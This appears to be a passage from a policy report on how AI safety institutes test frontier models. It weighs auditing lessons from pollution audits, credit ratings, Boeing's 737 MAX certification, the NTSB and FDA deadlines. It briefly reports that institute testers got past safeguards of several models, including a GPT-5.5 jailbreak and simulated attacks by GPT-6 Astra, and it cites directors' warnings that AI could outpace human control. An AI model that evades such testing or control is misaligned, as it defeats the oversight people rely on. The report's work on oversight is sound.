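The directors' main conclusion was that they "believe, though remain highly uncertain" that AI's abilities could outpace people's ability to control them. Burnham read these words to MPs, and The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes them. The directors were firmer about existing safety methods, which they said had "significant limitations". They had found no reliable evidence that these methods would be adequate for much more capable systems.

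Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter on 30 November, the day he gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of MPs who chair other committees. Outsiders could then judge the advice behind his policy, which is rarely possible with a confidential briefing. But the prime minister decided whether to publish the letter, and he might not have done so if it had embarrassed him.

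The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out several announcements made the same day. Burnham created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, promised to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's G20 presidency, and offered other governments the institute's expertise. The institute was to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

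It is hard to say how much of this the letter caused. A cyberattack had forced services at the work and pensions department offline the week before, and Burnham said AI tools had probably helped the attackers. He had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the letter's date. The extra money for frontier testing was already in the Budget. But the letter seems to have shaped how Burnham explained the danger, because he quoted its conclusion and made self-improving AI his main theme.

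The announcements did not change what developers must do. The letter's most important warning was about models that companies use internally. Less than two weeks earlier, the Commons business committee had listed weak controls on such use among the ten gaps it identified, but Burnham did not propose a law to close that gap. A week is too short to expect legislation, so the better test will be whether the Cabinet committee produces binding rules in 2027.

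Members of Parliament have had more difficulty reaching the institute than the prime minister has. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained in a letter of 7 September to Henry de Zoete, one of the institute's directors, that a meeting requested in July had not been confirmed until that week.

### Why the effect is hard to measure

Nobody can properly measure the effect of AI institutes by comparing models they tested with similar models they didn't. There are only a few frontier developers, they differ in many ways, and institutes usually test the most capable models. Because of the loss of access in September, the British institute could not examine three models from two companies before release, but that is far too few for a useful comparison.

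Secrecy is another obstacle. AISI says it cannot publish its methods in full because its work is sensitive. As a result, outsiders usually can't check whether a flaw was serious, whether the developer already knew about it or whether the fix worked.

Developers decide what to put in their system cards, so a count of how often the cards credit an institute reflects developers' habits as well as the institute's work. One company might credit an institute generously because the connection looks good, while another might describe the same help as routine testing by outside experts.

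Official totals are no easier to interpret. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament from March, Narayan (2026) said that the institute had found "a large number" of vulnerabilities. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the number at dozens, citing the department's annual report. In a review of its achievements in 2025, AISI reported 62,000 from a single exercise with Grey Swan, an AI security company. These figures can't all be counts of the same thing. The 62,000 are probably individual successful attacks, while "dozens" seems to refer to distinct weaknesses that a developer could fix.

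Most of this information comes from the institute and its parent department, which both had an interest in presenting the work as a success. DSIT's annual report does little to correct for this. Its only key indicator for trustworthy technology was the share of adults who had recently encountered potentially harmful content or behaviour online, which fell from 68% in mid-2024 to 66% a year later. That share would hardly change even if the institute had stopped chatbots from helping people make biological weapons.

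A public register of serious findings would be a better measure. For each finding, the institute could record how severe the flaw was, when the developer learned of it and fixed it, and whether a second test confirmed the fix. Entries could appear after a delay and leave out anything that would help an attacker. Software companies already publish similar records for ordinary security flaws, and in 2025 the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre studied how far that practice could work for AI safeguards. A register would show how often the institute's findings led to working fixes, though not how much harm the institute had prevented.

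### Whether testing makes unsafe products look safe

Sceptics of voluntary testing worry that it could lend credibility to unsafe products. A hospital manager who learns that a government institute has tested a model may assume that the model passed. The developer benefits from the institute's name, keeps control of the release and can cite the test when politicians propose a law. ARI (2026) and other campaign groups made a related point in a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, writing that companies' voluntary commitments to openness "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

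A customer who knew only that the British institute had examined GPT-5.6 might have felt reassured, even though the institute reported that its testers had got past the model's safeguards.

Defenders of the institutes usually reply that companies would release their models anyway, and that without an institute the public would know only what developers chose to reveal. The British institute also refuses to certify any system as safe, and its published results are often unflattering, including those on the GPT-5.5 jailbreak and the simulated attacks by GPT-6 Astra, both OpenAI models. It has found vulnerabilities in every system it has examined, so a company that wanted an easy endorsement would not choose it as a tester.

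This reply is convincing when the institute publishes its findings, but much weaker when it doesn't. Since June the American centre has tested American models without publishing reviews of them, so a developer can mention a government test whose results outsiders can't read. No survey seems to have measured whether customers trust a model more after hearing about such tests, so the size of the problem is unknown. Institutes could easily reduce it by requiring in their access agreements that a developer that mentions a test in public also publish the institute's own summary of the result.

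## Evidence from auditing and regulation in other industries

There are too few AI developers and institutes for a controlled comparison, but other industries have tried most of the arrangements now proposed for AI. Researchers and investigators have studied what happens when a company pays its own auditor, checks its own product or can ignore an investigator's advice, and when a regulator has to meet a deadline. The evidence varies in quality, from a randomised experiment to the study of a single disaster.

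### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should pay an auditor comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit of their emissions, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The rules were strict on paper: auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years running, and could lose their certificates for a false report.

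Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (US$480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed about half of them in a reformed system that differed from the old one in four ways:

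- **Assignment.** The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- **Payment.** A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- **Rechecking.** Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Bonuses.** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees an audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

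The colleges also rechecked a sample of plants in the old system, without warning the auditors. For airborne particles, auditors in the old system reported 7% of plants as over the legal limit, while the rechecks found 59%. The auditors reported 73% of plants as just under the limit, where a reading complies without being implausibly low, but only 19% of the rechecks fell there.

Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The reforms cut this by about 80%. Audit firms that worked in both systems at once reported more violations under the new rules, so the improvement came from better incentives and not just from better auditors.

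J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research network behind the study, reports that the plants also cut pollution by 28%. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The dirtiest plants faced the greatest risk of severe penalties from an honest report. The regulator threatened to close plants or ordered their power cut off in over 70% of cases where they exceeded the limit more than tenfold, compared with under 10% of cases where they were less than 50% over.

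The evidence that the reforms reduced false reports is stronger than the evidence that they reduced pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the measured reduction in pollution. Limiting the influence of the top 1% of readings nearly halves that reduction, although Duflo and colleagues had good reasons to think those readings were genuine. The study's two years may also have been too short for auditors and recheckers to start colluding. The researchers tentatively estimated that the reforms cost US$1,300 per plant and brought benefits of US$7,300.

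In 2012, Gujarat's pollution board approved random assignment of auditors, fixed fees and rechecking, and it introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the research. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither officials nor auditors can choose who audits which plant.

The same conflict of interest would arise under any AI law that let developers choose their auditors. But AI has no equivalent of a legal limit on particle emissions, and two competent teams can get quite different results from the same model, whereas measurements of the same chimney should be similar. Rechecking could still expose an AI auditor who had skipped the work, but a disagreement would be weaker evidence of dishonesty. The developer would also have to keep the tested version of the model available for the second team.

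Random assignment would be harder too, because there are only a few frontier developers and not many more qualified evaluators. Some evaluators would be ineligible because they already work for the developer. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor has to learn a client's books, and the same would make sense for AI because evaluators need time to learn a frontier developer's systems.

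### Credit ratings and FINRA

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. In 1974 Standard & Poor's (S&P) stopped charging investors for its ratings and began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared S&P's ratings with those of Moody's, which already charged issuers. Before the switch, S&P rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did. Afterwards S&P's ratings rose to match, but only for bonds that promised higher fees or had lower credit quality, where the incentive to rate generously was strongest.

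However, higher ratings are not necessarily wrong. Bonsall (2014) argues in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* that a contract with the issuer should give an agency more private information. The agency might raise a rating because it has learned something reassuring, and private information may matter most for weaker companies.

Other research makes the innocent explanation less likely. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, which compared ratings of the same companies by an agency paid by issuers and one paid by investors. The gap between the ratings was wider when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) reports that S&P and Moody's later settled with the US government over inflated ratings they gave mortgage-backed securities before the financial crisis.

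An AI auditor might have even less reason to protect its reputation than a rating agency. Bonds default often enough for investors to notice that an agency is too generous, but an auditor that underestimates a catastrophic risk may look competent for years. Bonsall's point about private information also applies to AI, but a law could give evaluators inside access without making them depend on the company's goodwill.

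FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulatory organisation, avoids the worst of the rating agencies' problem. Brokerage firms pay for it, but a firm that dislikes its findings can't hire a more lenient regulator instead. Its record is mixed. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) examined American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015, using disclosures that FINRA publishes. About 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct. Roughly half of those who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of that group found work in the industry again within a year.

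These figures don't show whether a government regulator would have done better. FINRA and its predecessor failed to uncover Bernard Madoff's fraud, which ran through an advisory business outside their authority. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, also missed it despite detailed warnings.

FINRA also has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can usually risk offending one of them. An AI watchdog might get most of its money from half a dozen developers, and losing one could force it to lay off staff.

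### Boeing's role in approving the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, delegates some of the checks on new designs to manufacturers under a programme that Congress mandated. The manufacturers' own employees carry out these checks on the FAA's behalf.

The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both crashes involved MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilot. In March 2020, investigators for a House committee found that Boeing had failed to classify MCAS as critical to safety. According to their preliminary report, quoted by Good Morning America, Boeing played down the software's novelty to avoid closer FAA scrutiny and extra pilot training.

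The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's final report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), blamed both Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). One of its main themes was "conflicted representation", meaning that the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA had divided loyalties. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* notes that the FAA also sometimes overruled its own technical experts. The plane had met the FAA's requirements, but Peter DeFazio, who chaired the committee, said it was "compliant and not safe".

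The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, which covers only the 737 MAX. It can't show how often delegation fails, because it doesn't compare the MAX with planes that the FAA examined more fully itself. Stephen Dickson, who then ran the FAA, denied that the system was broken but accepted that it could improve.

AI companies already do most of the testing of their own models, and outsiders have far fewer standards to check them against than aviation regulators do. The FAA approved a dangerous plane despite having detailed standards, so an auditor who checks only whether a developer has followed its own safety framework could easily approve a dangerous model.

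Investigators found that Boeing's description of the MCAS software affected how closely the FAA examined it, which is probably their most useful finding for AI. An AI developer would have similar influence if it could decide that a new version was only a minor update, or that a certain ability didn't need testing. These decisions would come up far more often than in aviation, because developers change their models every few months. Auditors therefore need the right to choose what they examine.

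### An investigator without power to enforce

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American transport accidents and recommends changes, but it can't make anyone adopt them. Congress created it in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation and moved it out in 1974. Investigations may have to criticise the department's own transport rules, so Congress wanted investigators to be "totally separate and independent". The president nominates the board's five members for five-year terms and the Senate confirms them. The board can subpoena evidence.

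The board has used this independence to criticise the regulator. In January 2024 a panel blew off a Boeing 737 in flight because four bolts were missing. The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* (2025) attributes the accident to Boeing's failure to train and supervise its workers properly, and lists the FAA's ineffective oversight as a contributing cause.

The NTSB can only give advice, but recipients have carried out 82% of the more than 13,000 recommendations it has closed. This high share overstates the board's influence, because it leaves out recommendations that are still open and some recipients might have made the changes anyway. At the end of 2025, the Coast Guard and the transportation department and its agencies had 197 open recommendations with responses that the board considered unacceptable, including 60 for the FAA. A journalism centre found that the federal rail regulator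 had acted on only five of 81 recommendations, according to *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026).

Public attention seems to affect how quickly officials respond to safety recommendations. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) issued urgent recommendations that March, and the transportation secretary acted on them immediately. But *NTSB Presses Congress to Enact All 50 DCA Collision Safety Fixes* (de Vries, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the board's chair was still pressing Congress to enact all 50 recommendations from the accident. Less prominent recommendations can go unadopted. In 2019 the board asked the FAA to bring all air tours in powered aircraft under one set of standards. The FAA did not do so, and in 2025 the board stopped pursuing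 the recommendation and recorded the FAA's response as unacceptable.

The NTSB's 82% figure is a poor guide to how often AI developers would follow an institute's advice. The NTSB has legal independence and can demand evidence, while most AI institutes have neither. Many NTSB recommendations also go to regulators that can turn them into binding rules. AI institutes mostly advise developers directly, and outside the EU there is usually no regulator to take up advice that a developer rejects. If a recommendation took six years to resolve, several generations of AI models would also be released in the meantime.

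The board publishes each recommendation, the recipient's response and whether that response was good enough. This is a useful precedent for a register of AI institutes' findings. A British equivalent of the board could have investigated the AI Security Institute's testing accident of July 2026.

### Drug reviews and deadlines

Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that help fund reviews by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and in return the agency has promised to work to deadlines. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. By 2008 the agency's goal was to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. Faster reviews got useful drugs to patients sooner but gave reviewers less time to find problems.

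Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard professor, studied whether the time pressure had made the FDA's drug reviews less reliable. In 2008 he and his colleagues reported that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely than others to have safety problems later. The FDA found mistakes in the data, and Carpenter published corrected figures. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety Risks* reports that 88 drugs approved near deadlines between 1993 and 2005 had a 15% chance of a severe safety problem. Carpenter acknowledged the mistakes but said that the FDA's records also contained errors and that his conclusion still held.

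Fifteen per cent of 88 drugs is only about 13, so reclassifying a few could noticeably change the result. Carpenter published a follow-up with different colleagues in 2012. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli objected that the follow-up also contained clear errors and omitted obvious alternative explanations. For example, a drug with worrying trial results might take reviewers until the deadline to assess and later cause harm, even if the deadline did not affect the quality of the review.

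The evidence against deadlines is therefore suggestive at best, and it is even weaker as evidence against industry fees, because the fees and the deadlines began at the same time. A drug company also can't take its fee to a more lenient agency, so the FDA doesn't face the rating agencies' main temptation, which is to be lenient to win business.

The deadlines proposed for AI are much shorter. Demis Hassabis's plan and the American executive order of June 2026 both allow up to 30 days. Reviewers short of time would probably drop the slowest tests first, such as studies of how much a model helps people do something dangerous.

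With no deadline, however, officials could delay a model indefinitely without giving a reason. A law could set a short deadline and let testers extend it, with written reasons, if the first results were alarming. Testing would also have to continue after release because, unlike an approved drug, which stays the same molecule, a model can be changed by its developer the following week.

### Which safeguards have the strongest support

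Random assignment, pooled funds and rechecking have the strongest support, but only in combination, because the Gujarat experiment introduced them together. Duflo and colleagues explain why each might fail alone. Without rechecks, a plant could secretly pay its assigned auditor for a good report. Rechecks would be less effective if auditors still needed plants to rehire them. A randomly assigned auditor might skip the measurements if the fee didn't cover their cost.

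Of the American proposals, the Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse is closest to Gujarat's model, but it would be voluntary, whereas Gujarat's plants had to submit audits.

Of the three reforms, rechecking has the most evidence for its individual effect, though none of that evidence comes from randomisation. An auditor's reports on plants in the old system became more accurate when colleges had recently rechecked one of that auditor's clients. Reported pollution in the reformed system also rose sharply when bonuses for accuracy began, and the regulator needed rechecks to calculate those bonuses. Rechecking may also be the easiest reform to introduce for AI, because a safety institute could repeat a random sample of private auditors' tests even if developers still chose the auditors.

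The credit-rating studies suggest that evaluators rate a company more generously when they depend on it, which is part of the case for pooled funds. Pooling removes an evaluator's dependence on any single company but not on the industry as a whole, so the fees should be compulsory and set by someone other than the developers.

The evidence for publication is weaker. The Indian state of Maharashtra began publishing star ratings of large plants' emissions in 2017. According to J-PAL, pilot results suggest that rated plants became more likely to receive a legally actionable notice from the regulator, but this is not yet evidence of cleaner air. In Gujarat, plants cut their pollution because of reports sent to the regulator. Publication is still valuable because, without the NTSB's public records, people would have little chance of finding out which agencies have rejected its advice.
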